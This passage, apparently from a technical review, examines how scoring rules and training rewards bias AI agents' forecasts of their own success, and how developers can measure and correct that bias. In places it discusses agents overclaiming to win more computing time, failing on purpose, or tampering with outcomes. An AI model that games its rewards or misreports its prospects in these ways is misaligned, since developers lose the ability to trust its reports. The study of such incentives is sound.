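Even an agent that always does its best may influence the outcome through its forecast. A developer who reads "30%" might assign an engineer to help or cut the agent's computing budget, and either choice changes the chance of success. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a similar case, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and customers read the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. In one version of the example, 10%, 60% and 90%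 are all honest forecasts, because each brings about the probability it states.

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is provably not honest in some situations, even if only one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen influence of the forecast on the outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

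The effect on a self-forecast depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose a developer gives more computing time to bugs with higher forecasts, so that every ten percentage points added to the forecast raise the agent's chance of fixing the bug by two points. If an honest forecast would be 60%, the agent scores best under the Brier score alone by reporting 63%, which leads to a true chance of 61%. If an honest forecast would be 40%, it scores best by reporting 37%. The agent gains a little by making the likelier result more certain.

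Adding a point for success, which removed the incentive to fail on purpose, makes this second problem worse. The agent with an honest forecast of 60% now does best by reporting 80%, though its true chance of success is then only 64%. The agent with an honest forecast of 40% does best by reporting 53%. Both overclaim because a higher forecast gets them more computing time, and the extra successes add more reward than the lost accuracy takes away. A developer could see this bias under a reward that penalizes errors equally in both directions and mistake it for the effect of an asymmetric penalty.

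Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecast's influence is limited, a suitable proper rule can make the error as small as the developer likes for two outcomes, such as success or failure, but no rule can do this for three or more. Even with two outcomes, the stakes must vary enormously between probabilities, which is a practical drawback because a model might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%.

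A simpler remedy is to train the forecaster by adjusting its forecast while holding the probability of the outcome fixed, and to repeat this as new outcomes come in. The forecaster then has no incentive to steer events, and under suitable conditions its forecasts become honest. A developer could approximate this by training the agent's forecasts on recorded results, or by hiding some forecasts from whoever assigns the computing time and scoring only the hidden ones. The results of Oesterheld and colleagues come from mathematics and simulations rather than trained models, so it is unknown how strongly a language model would learn to exploit its influence.

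## Can the bias be read from past forecasts and removed?

A developer who takes over a trained agent may not know which penalties shaped its forecasts, but can record what it forecast and how each task turned out. Economists have long worked with such records because professional forecasters rarely reveal how they are penalized for errors. Under certain assumptions, they can infer from a record how the penalties for forecasting too high and too low compare, but other explanations often fit the same record. Removing a bias is easier than explaining it, because a correction works as long as the pattern continues, whatever caused it.

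### Working back from errors to costs

If each unit of overclaiming is penalized four times as heavily as each unit of underclaiming, the best forecast is the 20th percentile of the likely results. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, assume that the forecaster chose the best forecast, then work out which penalties would have made it the best.

Suppose an agent forecasts how many bugs it will fix in each of 100 batches, and falls short in 20 of them. If it forecasts as well as it can, its forecasts are 20th percentiles, and the implied penalty for falling short is 80/20, or four times, the penalty for exceeding the forecast. For a shortfall rate of α, the ratio is (1 − α)/α, so an agent that falls short half the time treats both errors equally.

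Small samples give very rough ratios. With 20 shortfalls in 100 batches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4:1 to 7:1. With four in 20, it runs from about 1.3:1 to 16:1.

If the penalty rises with the square of the error, α is overclaiming's share of the total error, so the sizes of the errors matter as well as their number. An agent whose overclaims add up to 40 bugs and whose underclaims add up to 60 has an α of 0.4, which means it puts 1.5 times as much weight on overclaiming as on underclaiming.

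The method also allows a partial check on whether the forecaster used its information well. If it did, a single penalty ratio should fit its record, whatever it knew at the time of each forecast. Suppose the agent falls short of its forecast in 5% of Python batches and 35% of JavaScript batches. No single ratio explains both figures, so either the agent ignored the programming language when forecasting or it faced different penalties for the two languages. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005) develops this check into a formal test.

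### What the method found in economic forecasts

In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann applied the method to 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, measured in current prices, who had each answered a quarterly survey at least 20 times. Ninety of the 108 predicted too little growth on average. A standard test, which assumes that the penalty rises with the square of the error and is the same for forecasts that are too high or too low, found significant bias in 29 forecasters at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about five.

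Fairly small differences in penalty would explain this. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so overpredicting growth counted at most 2.3 times as much as underpredicting it. The researchers then gave each forecaster their own penalty ratio and tested whether it fitted the forecaster's whole record. They repeated the test with seven sets of background information, such as past errors. With two of these sets, only seven and five forecasters failed the test, about as many as would be expected by chance.

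That doesn't show that the forecasters used their information well, because the test is weak with so few forecasts per person. Elliott and colleagues also show that poor use of information can cancel out the effect of unequal penalties, so that the forecasts look unbiased.

Comparing forecasters who probably face different penalties for their errors gives more direct evidence. Academic economists have less reason than bank economists to fear one kind of error more than the other. In a second survey, the estimates for six academics were closer to equal penalties than those for 12 industry economists and 15 bank economists. The test rejected the joint assumption of equal penalties and good use of information for six bank economists, one industry economist and no academics. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

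The researchers' estimates have held up less well for government budget forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions* (Monostoriné Grolmusz, 2023) reprints the published figures. For the IMF's current-year forecasts, the simplest estimates of α were between 0.16 and 0.24 for Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. These imply that forecasting too small a deficit carried a penalty three to five times as large as forecasting too large a one.

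Monostoriné Grolmusz repeated the analysis with forecasts from 1980 to 2017 and got estimates between 0.29 and 0.43 for the same four countries, none of them significantly different from 0.5. Across all countries, forecast horizons and versions of the test, the new tests rejected equal penalties in 10% of cases, compared with about half in the original. The replication covered different years, so the penalties may have changed, and the original ratios may also have been partly noise.

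### Why different causes leave the same record

A record of past forecasts can be biased because of unequal penalties, poor use of information, or a skewed distribution of results. Research on stock analysts shows that these causes are hard to tell apart. Clatworthy, Peel and Pope (2005), in *Are Analysts' Loss Functions Asymmetric?*, examined 79,653 forecasts of quarterly company earnings, each the median of several analysts' forecasts. The forecasts were too high by an average of about 0.11% of the share price, yet only 37% of them were too high, while 51% were too low and 12% were exactly right. A small number of earnings results were so far below forecast that they outweighed the more frequent underestimates.

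The two methods therefore give opposite results about which error is worse for the analysts. If the penalty rises in proportion to the error, the analysts seem to treat overprediction as about 1.4 times as bad as underprediction. If the penalty rises with the square of the error, the same record suggests that underprediction is worse for them.

Basu and Markov (2004), in *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, argue that analysts try to minimise their absolute error. Under that assumption, they found almost no sign that analysts use information poorly. Analysts would then forecast the median, which is too optimistic on average when a few terrible results pull mean earnings below it.

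Clatworthy and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from unequal penalties. If analysts minimise absolute error, their bias should depend on the skew of a company's results but not on their variance. Under the smooth linex penalty described earlier, the bias should grow with the variance. They measured skew and variance over each company's previous eight quarters and found that variance predicted the errors better. They concluded that analysts face a larger penalty for underpredicting earnings than for overpredicting them, perhaps because they depend on company managers for information. Christodoulakis, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *On the Term Structure of Loss Preference Asymmetry in Earnings Forecasts*, also found unequal penalties when they estimated them company by company.

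But both conclusions rest on assumptions about how analysts forecast. If analysts were just more optimistic about companies they understood less well, their bias would also grow with the variance. The two measures were also hard to separate statistically, with a correlation of −0.87. Variance alone explained less than 3% of the variation in errors.

Self-forecasts of an amount can mislead in the same way. If the earlier agent, which finishes either a whole job or half of it, always forecast the median, it would overstate its average result by 20 points even without an unequal penalty.

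### When the percentile is right but the costs are still unknown

In a chapter written with Lieli and Stinchcombe, Monostoriné Grolmusz writes that very different penalties can lead to the same percentile. Even researchers who identify a forecaster's percentile correctly may therefore not be able to tell which penalties produced it.

Suppose an agent fixes 20 bugs, and its penalty is the difference between the squares of its forecast and the result. A forecast of 30 has a penalty of 900 − 400 = 500, and a forecast of 10 has a penalty of 400 − 100 = 300, so overclaiming has the larger penalty. With square roots instead of squares, the penalties are about 1.0 for a forecast of 30 and 1.3 for a forecast of 10, so underclaiming has the larger penalty. The best forecast under both penalties is the median of the possible results, because neither squares nor square roots change the order of those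 results. An agent that always gave its best forecast would therefore produce the same record under either penalty, and the original method would give equal penalties for overclaiming and underclaiming.

That method assumes that the penalty depends only on the gap between forecast and result, not on their levels. Monostoriné Grolmusz doesn't reject the method, but argues that its users should justify this assumption in each case. For the IMF and OECD forecasts, changing the assumed penalty could even reverse which error appeared to be penalized more heavily. *Testable implications of forecast optimality* (2005) presents a way to test forecasts without knowing the penalties, but it requires assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

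Yes-or-no forecasts reveal even less. Suppose an agent says yes whenever its chance of success is above some threshold. If it succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks and says yes to a share *q*, Lieli and Stinchcombe's result is that the threshold lies between

(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) and *p*/*q*.

If the agent fixes 60% of bugs and says yes to 90%, its threshold is at most 67%, so the penalty for a false yes is at most twice the penalty for a false no. If it says yes to only 20%, its threshold is at least 50%, so the penalty for a false yes is at least as large as the penalty for a false no. Each record limits the threshold in only one direction.

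Monostoriné Grolmusz used these limits to study analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares in Goldman Sachs and 3M. The results depended on how "hold" was counted. Counting it as "sell" made the analysts look more willing to issue false sell recommendations, while counting it as "buy" suggested the opposite. A developer who must classify "this should probably work" as a yes or a no faces the same difficulty.

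### Shifted or exaggerated probabilities

A record of probabilities is easier to interpret, because different causes of bias affect different parts of the scale. Outcome weighting multiplies every forecast's odds of success by the same factor, so it shifts the log-odds by a constant. Exaggeration multiplies the log-odds, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. The table compares the two.

| True chance of success | Stated if successes are weighted 4:1 | Stated if log-odds are doubled |
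|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 73% | 31% |
| 60% | 86% | 69% |
| 80% | 94% | 94% |

A researcher can look for these patterns by fitting a line to past results:

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the stated forecast.

If a 4:1 weighting on successes is the only cause of bias, the slope *b* is 1 and the shift *a* is −log 4, or about −1.39. If the agent instead states twice the true log-odds, the slope is 0.5 and the shift is zero. Telling these two biases apart requires tasks of varied difficulty, because both produce a forecast of 94% when the true chance is 80%.

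Suppose a weather presenter forecasts a 20% chance of rain on days when it rains only 5% of the time, perhaps because viewers resent an unexpected soaking more than an unexpected dry day. A weighting of nearly 5:1 towards rain would produce this forecast, but it would also turn a true chance of 50% into a forecast of 83%. If it rains on half of the days to which the presenter gives 50%, a constant weighting can't explain the record, because the presenter is overstating small chances in particular.

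Even a clean shift with a slope of 1 can have a cause other than unequal training weights. Suppose an agent learned to forecast on bugs it fixes half the time, then moves to a project where it fixes only a fifth. If successes and failures each show the same signs as before, the agent will overstate its odds by a factor of four on every bug. Its record would look exactly like that of an agent trained with successes weighted four times as heavily as failures.

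A slope below 1 is also ambiguous, because random variation in the forecasts can cause it. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of fixing each bug but states random forecasts between 40% and 80%. It will succeed 60% of the time at every level it states, so the fitted slope will be zero even though the agent has no general tendency to exaggerate. And if an agent learned the best report under an unequal but proper rule, such as the Brier-log hybrid, its record would not show the inequality.

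Average forecasts are even weaker evidence. Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 77% on average but succeeded on 22% of tasks, which correspond to odds of 3.35 and 0.28. If outcome weighting were the only cause and every task were equally hard, the ratio of those odds would mean that training weighted successes about 12 times as heavily as failures. If the model instead had a 4% chance on half the tasks and a 40% chance on the rest, its success rate would still be 22%, but an average estimate of 77% would require a weighting of about 33 to 1.

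The same calculation also gives different ratios for different questions. When the prompt told Gemini 3 Pro to search for bugs first, its average estimate fell to 62%, which would imply a ratio of about 6:1. The model's training was the same in both cases, so at least one of these ratios can't be the weighting used in training.

### Correcting new forecasts

A developer can correct forecasts without knowing what caused the bias. The first step is to collect forecasts and outcomes under the conditions in which the agent will work, keeping the wording of the question, the tools and the stage at which the agent answers the same. The record should also include some tasks with low forecasts, because a developer who delegates only bugs with forecasts above 80% can't learn how often the agent succeeds when it forecasts 30%.

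The developer then fits the shift and the slope, usually by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Machine-learning researchers call this correction Platt scaling. Forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the developer has to replace them with values such as 0.5% and 99.5%.

Take the agent from the first section that states 90% for easier bugs and 50% for harder ones, but fixes 80% and 40% of them. The fitted slope is about 0.82 and the shift about −0.41. These turn 90% into 80% and 50% into 40%, as they should. For a new bug with a forecast of 70%, the corrected figure is

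0.82 × 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.29 in log-odds, or about 57%.

If the agent adds ten points to every forecast, the right answer is 60%. The straight line is only approximate between the levels in the record, but its estimate is much closer than the original 70%.

Because this correction is fitted to outcomes, it reflects what the agent actually learned. The formula that reverses known weights overcorrects if training stopped before the agent had fully learned the penalty.

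The method needs plenty of data. Suppose training weighted successes 4:1, and the record contains 50 bugs with an 80% chance of success and 50 with a 40% chance. If the developer assumes a slope of 1 and estimates only the shift, the implied ratio will usually be between about 2.6:1 and 6.2:1. If the developer also estimates the slope, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, too wide a range to distinguish a shift from exaggeration. With 1,000 bugs, the slope's range narrows to about 0.84 to 1.16. For a short record, estimating only the shift is probably safer.

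The last step is to test the correction on tasks that weren't used to fit it, preferably more recent ones. The developer should compare the Brier score of the corrected forecasts with the scores of the original forecasts and a constant forecast equal to the past success rate. If the corrected forecasts can't beat the constant, they don't help the developer choose between tasks. As long as the slope is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

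### When a correction fails

A single correction can do harm if the penalty varied between types of task. Suppose training weighted failures four times as heavily as successes for security fixes, and did the reverse for interface changes. An agent with an 80% chance of success on the security fixes and a 40% chance on the interface changes would forecast 50% and 73%, respectively. A correction fitted to both types together would have a negative slope, so it would convert higher forecasts into lower estimated chances of success. The developer could fit a separate correction for each type, but would need enough outcomes for each and would have to know which types the training had treated differently.

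The correction also has little information to use when forecasts cluster at one value. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%. If an agent forecasts 99% for every task, the developer can only replace that number with the overall success rate. Similarly, if a penalty causes an agent to forecast 0% for tasks with different chances of success, no adjustment can recover those differences from the forecasts.

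A good correction can become wrong when the tasks change. For example, the agent may move to a project with stricter hidden tests, where the signs it relies on no longer mean the same thing. Larger changes probably matter more. In the *Blind Spots* comparison, moving to a harder benchmark widened the gap between forecasts and success rates by only two or three percentage points for each model. A correction fitted on the easier benchmark might have removed most of the average bias on the harder one, though the researchers didn't test this.

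The penalties for errors can also change over time. Monostoriné Grolmusz describes a study of the US Federal Reserve by Capistrán. It found that the central bank treated inflation above its target as worse than inflation below it while Paul Volcker was chairman, but had done the opposite before then. A correction fitted to the earlier forecasts would have pushed the later ones in the wrong direction.

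Retraining can do the same to an agent. It may change the agent's success rate, its forecasts or both, so the developer needs a fresh record after every update. The risk is greater if the developer trains on the corrected forecasts. Suppose an agent with a 60% chance of success states 27% because of a 4:1 penalty on overclaiming, and the developer's correction turns this back into 60%. If the next round of training applies the same penalty to the corrected forecast, the agent will score best when the corrected forecast is 27%. It can do this by stating 9%, which the old correction turns into 27%, so the bias remains.

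## Which rewards and questions produce an unbiased self-forecast?

Developers can train a model with a reward that is highest when the model reports its true probability of success. In experiments, this removed most of the overclaiming on tasks like the training tasks, but much less on other tasks. Developers who can't retrain a model can only change the question, and there is little evidence on how well that improves current models' predictions of their own success.

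### Rewarding the answer and the forecast together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer a question, reason about how its answer might be wrong, and then state a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*².

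They prove that the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

The researchers trained one copy on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked needed sources, and another on mathematics problems. They then tested both on other kinds of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
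|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: the same, minus the Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56% | 0.39 | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: reward for right answers only | 73% | 0.26 | 53% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: the same, minus the Brier score | 73% | 0.10 | 51% | 0.25 |

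Adding the Brier score barely reduced accuracy. On other kinds of question, it roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining error was above 0.2, which is still large, and at least part of it was overclaiming. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one question, at most one could be right, so its confidence in them should have totalled no more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets.

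Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. When the researchers told the HotpotQA copy to skip that reasoning, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the reasoning to the copy rewarded only for right answers lowered its error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training over many thresholds

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Each training prompt gave a random threshold *t* between 0 and 1 and told the model to answer only if its confidence was above *t*, since a wrong answer lost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, or 99 points at a threshold of 0.99.

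A model that followed these instructions would reveal its probability of being correct through its choices. Qwen3-4B, trained this way on mathematics problems, didn't learn to do so. How often it abstained hardly depended on the threshold. It abstained too often at a threshold of zero, where guessing carries no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at a threshold of 100%. Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar result when they varied the stated penalty from problem to problem.

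The penalty may be part of the cause. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of *t*/(1 − *t*) is infinite, because the few prompts with thresholds near 1 carry enormous penalties. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the threshold would therefore do best by abstaining on every prompt.

Wu and colleagues' second method worked much better. The model states a confidence *q*, and the researchers calculate what it would have earned at every threshold *t* if it had answered whenever *q* was at least *t*. They first rescale the points so that a right answer always earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2*t* − 1. This removes the enormous penalties, and the model should still answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. Averaged over evenly spread thresholds, the reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, the same reward that Damani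 and colleagues used. Without the rescaling, the average is the Brier-log hybrid.

On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.22 for a copy trained only on right answers. On a harder set called BeyondAIME, the model's error was 0.18 and the copy's was 0.56. Accuracy on this set was slightly higher with the new reward (40% against 36%).

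The researchers also gave the model SimpleQA's factual questions, of which it answered only 6% correctly. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training. Nearly all of this error must be overclaiming, because a model that is right 6% of the time can underclaim very little. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects. The ranking of answers did improve (AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70), but the model's stated confidence would still badly mislead a developer who relied on it.

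### Scoring forecasts against the outcome of a whole task

In both studies, the model rated an answer it had already written. Ashutosh Hathidara, of the software company SAP, came closer to testing self-forecasts in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026. Qwen2.5-7B worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, for up to 30 steps. At each step, it chose an action and stated its chance of completing the whole task.

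During training, the agent made six attempts at each task. It received one reward for succeeding and another for a forecast that matched the attempt's outcome. The method subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the GRPO distortion described earlier. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts both before and after training, so there was no sign that it had learned to fail on purpose.

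Hathidara compared four forecast rewards with a control that rewarded only success and the correct format. One bonus favours forecasts near 50%, and another favours forecasts far from the group's average. The balanced versions give successes and failures equal total weight within each group.

| Reward | Average forecast, all steps | Average forecast, first three steps | Calibration error, all steps | Calibration error, first three steps |
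|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 48% | 0.419 | 0.277 |
| Format only | 47% | 48% | 0.429 | 0.290 |
| Brier, middling bonus | 16% | 19% | 0.115 | 0.051 |
| Balanced Brier, middling bonus | 16% | 18% | 0.114 | 0.054 |
| Brier, spread bonus | 9% | 11% | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| Balanced Brier, spread bonus | 8% | 10% | 0.053 | 0.133 |

Failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, compared with 19–20% of the first three steps. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement in calibration came from learning these low rates. An agent that always forecast 5% would have almost no calibration error over all steps and a Brier score about as good as the trained agents' scores.

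The middling bonus biases the best forecast. Hathidara added it to stop forecasts from collapsing to 0% or 100%. For an agent with a true chance *p* that forecasts *c*, the part of the expected reward that depends on *c* is

−(*c* − *p*)² + 0.4*c*(1 − *c*),

which is highest at *c* = (*p* + 0.2)/1.4. An agent with no chance of success should therefore forecast 14%, one with a 60% chance should forecast 57%, and one that is certain to succeed should forecast 86%.

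Over all steps, the formula predicts an average forecast of about 18%, and the measured average was 16%, so the bonus could explain nearly all of the remaining overclaiming. In the first three steps, the formula predicts 28%, but the measured average was 19%, almost exactly the success rate. This match may come from two errors that cancel. The agent's average forecast hardly changed between early and late steps, although its true chances changed a lot. The many late steps in failing attempts probably pulled its early forecasts down while the bonus pushed them up.

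The balanced version is a form of outcome weighting. If one attempt in six succeeds, that success counts five times as much as each failure, so the best forecast for an agent with a one-in-six chance is 50%. The same calculation gives 50% for any group with both successes and failures, if the agent knows only the group's success rate. Yet the balanced version's average forecasts were 16% and 18%, almost the same as the unbalanced version's. Groups in which every attempt failed had no successes to weight more heavily, and long failed attempts supplied most of the steps. Training may also have ended before the weighting took full effect, but with one training run per reward, it is hard to tell.

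Of the four rewards, the spread bonus gave the lowest calibration error overall but the highest in the first three steps, where the agent underclaimed by about nine percentage points. A developer who wants a forecast before delegating a task should therefore judge calibration on early forecasts. Hathidara didn't train a working agent with the Brier score and no bonus, so the obvious unbiased reward remains untested in this setting.

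Training also improved discrimination in the first three steps, from an AUROC of 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not significantly better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, where its AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. This is partly expected, because attempts at the same task start out identical and the events that make them differ may not have happened yet. Users can decide which tasks to delegate from a ranking of tasks, but they need forecasts that tell attempts apart to decide when to stop a struggling agent.

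In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the trained agent got better at telling attempts apart early on. But a control trained without the forecast reward did about as well over the first three steps, so that reward may not have caused the improvement.

Hathidara also trained copies on recorded attempts from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and found that six forecast rewards gave similar AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.88. One was absolute error, which in theory pushes forecasts to 0% or 100%. AUROC doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, so these results don't show whether the rewards cause bias.

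### Choosing between the task and a lottery

Economists often measure a person's belief by offering a choice between a bet on the belief and a lottery with known odds. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) uses a version named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak.

Suppose a coding agent states a probability *y* of fixing a bug, and the developer then draws a random percentage. If the draw is above *y*, the agent gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, it wins the same prize if it fixes the bug. An agent with a 60% chance of fixing the bug has a 68% chance of the prize if it states 60%, but only 66% if it states 40% or 80%. If it overclaims, it sometimes has to fix the bug to win when the lottery offers better odds, and if it underclaims, it sometimes gets a lottery ticket with worse odds than fixing the bug.

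In general, an agent with a true chance *p* that forecasts *y* wins the prize with probability *py* + (1 − *y*²)/2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2*py* − *y*², which is the expected reward in Damani and colleagues' method. The lottery, the averaged thresholds and the combined reward therefore give the same incentive.

Both options in the lottery format offer the same prize, so an agent's attitude to risk shouldn't affect its choice, whereas it did in Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts.

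Pęski and Stewart also show that, for some questions, any reward for an honest forecast can change how the agent does the task. If an agent earns a fixed amount for each bug it fixes in a batch, a developer can reward an honest forecast of the number it will fix without affecting which fixes it chooses. But any payment that rewards an honest forecast of its chance of fixing at least eight in ten will sometimes give it a reason to choose different fixes.

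A developer who isn't training the agent has no real prize to offer, so the choice is hypothetical. The developer can ask whether the agent would rather bet on fixing the bug or on a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, then repeat the question with other odds. The chance of winning at which the agent switches to the lottery is its estimated probability of fixing the bug. No published study seems to have tested this on current models predicting their own success.

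*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) reports the closest test, the Delegate Game, which used models released up to August 2025. For each question, a model could answer or pass it to a teammate whose past results appeared in the prompt. A teammate with a 70% record is much like a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. Almost all the models delegated more to better teammates, but their choices depended only weakly on whether they could answer the question themselves. Some rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. If a model with a 60% chance of success keeps a task until the alternative offers 90%, its choices will suggest 90% confidence, when it may just prefer to do the work itself. A lottery might reduce the effect of this preference, since it doesn't involve handing over the work.

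Newer models can make such choices consistently when they have no stake in the outcome. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a table of past cases and a new case. In separate sessions, the models estimated a probability for the new case and made nine yes-or-no decisions with different penalties for errors. GPT-5.5's decisions had a single switching point as the penalties changed in every case with reasoning on, but in only 82–90% of cases without it. For GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning, the probabilities implied by the decisions were close to the stated ones.

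Sun and colleagues also found that training a model's stated probabilities didn't necessarily improve its decisions. After such training, the loss due to Qwen3-8B's inaccurate probabilities in medical cases fell by 0.08, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible loss. But the total loss from its decisions, which the researchers asked for separately, fell by only about 0.03. An asymmetric penalty on stated forecasts might likewise leave a model's choices mostly unchanged. If so, a mismatch between its forecasts and its choices could reveal the bias, but the researchers didn't test this.

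Agreement between forecasts and choices is weaker evidence, because both may share the same error. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that four models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later commit to an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A stated 80% may partly reflect readiness to go ahead, and so could choosing the task over a lottery.

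Older models sometimes misunderstood questions about odds. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 in 81% of cases when asked simply for fair betting odds on its answers. Another option, used in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025), is to ask a model which of two answers it is more confident in. This ranks the answers but can't show whether all the forecasts are too high.

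### Should the question explain the scoring?

Explaining a scoring rule can make people's reports less accurate, even if the rule rewards honesty. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) that used a rule converting a forecast's score into a chance of winning a prize. People reported their beliefs more accurately when the researchers told them only that honesty would maximize their expected payment than when the researchers described the payments in detail.

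Language models may react differently. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a medical condition, with and without telling them that squared error would determine their score. Telling them changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the question did, but it changed Llama 4's answers considerably more. These forecasts were about patients, and a model might be more sensitive to scoring when it forecasts its own work.

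A developer can truthfully promise that honesty scores best only if the rule is proper. Under outcome weighting, the promise would be false.

### Asking a separate forecaster

A developer could also get the forecast from a separate copy of the model that won't do the work. This copy can't make its forecast come true by failing, and it has no work of its own to defend. To examine how models defend their own work, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents answers as either the model's own or the user's.

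But removing the forecaster's stake in the result is not enough, because a copy has the same training as the original and so shares any habit of overclaiming or underclaiming. Kaddour and colleagues collected all their forecasts from separate copies, and the forecasts made before the work began still overestimated success by at least 35 percentage points.

Having a different model make the forecast would avoid the shared habits but might lose information. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models to predict features of one model's answers, such as whether a number would be even. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although both had trained on examples of Llama's behaviour. The advantage held only for simple features, and the models struggled with longer outputs such as stories, so this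 self-knowledge may not help much with a long coding task.

A third option is to train a separate forecaster on the agent's past results with a proper scoring rule, so the penalties that shaped the agent's own reports don't affect the forecast. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge answers from the copy rewarded only for being right. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on similar questions and 0.24 on other kinds, only slightly worse than with the combined reward.

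The reinforcement learning method PPO already trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, and Wu and colleagues used it as a forecaster. On BeyondAIME, the critic's calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the confidence stated by the model trained with the averaged thresholds. On SimpleQA, the critic was less well calibrated than the stated confidence, with an error of 0.67 compared with 0.46.

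The critic's estimate also changed as the model worked, dropping when the model ran into a contradiction but not at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. Wu and colleagues see this as a flaw because they wanted to rate individual steps. It may be reasonable for a forecast of final success, since an undetected mistake gives the forecaster no evidence of trouble.

### Putting past results in the prompt

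The simplest way to inform a forecast is to tell the agent how often it has succeeded. If it fixed 12 of the last 20 similar bugs, 60% is a sensible starting point, though with only 20 results the standard error is about 11 points.

Models don't always use such information about themselves, as Barkan and colleagues' contracts and Wang's test with models' own scores both showed.

Models seem to learn better from records about other things than from records of their own performance. The models in Ackerman's game responded to their teammate's record. In Sun and colleagues' simplest problems, several models with reasoning switched on used the table of past cases to reach correct probabilities and decisions. Some of these models were much newer than the ones Barkan and colleagues tested, so the difference may be due to progress in the models rather than a special difficulty with self-knowledge.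 A developer could check by giving one model the same record twice, presented once as its own and once as another agent's.

An agent that uses its record well can still make a bad forecast if the past tasks it relies on differ too much from the new one. For example, results on easy bugs would make its forecast for hard bugs too high.

### Recursive forecasting for long tasks

Training on final outcomes is slow when a project takes months. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes scoring each forecast against the next one, and only the last against the actual outcome. The proposal is for models that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering, and no experiment has tested it yet.

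Suppose a project will take three months and has a 60% chance of success. At the start, the model predicts the forecast it will give after one month. After one month, it predicts the forecast it will give after two months, and after two months it predicts the outcome. If the model expects its one-month forecast to be 80% with probability two thirds and 20% with probability one third, its best first forecast is the weighted average, 60%. When every later forecast is unbiased, predicting the next forecast gives the same number as predicting the outcome.

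Arun lists several conditions for an unbiased self-forecast. The developer must score the last forecast against a result that the AI can't tamper with, and the AI must believe that the developer will do this. The forecasts shouldn't have much influence on the outcome, and nobody should train another system to produce favourable forecasts.

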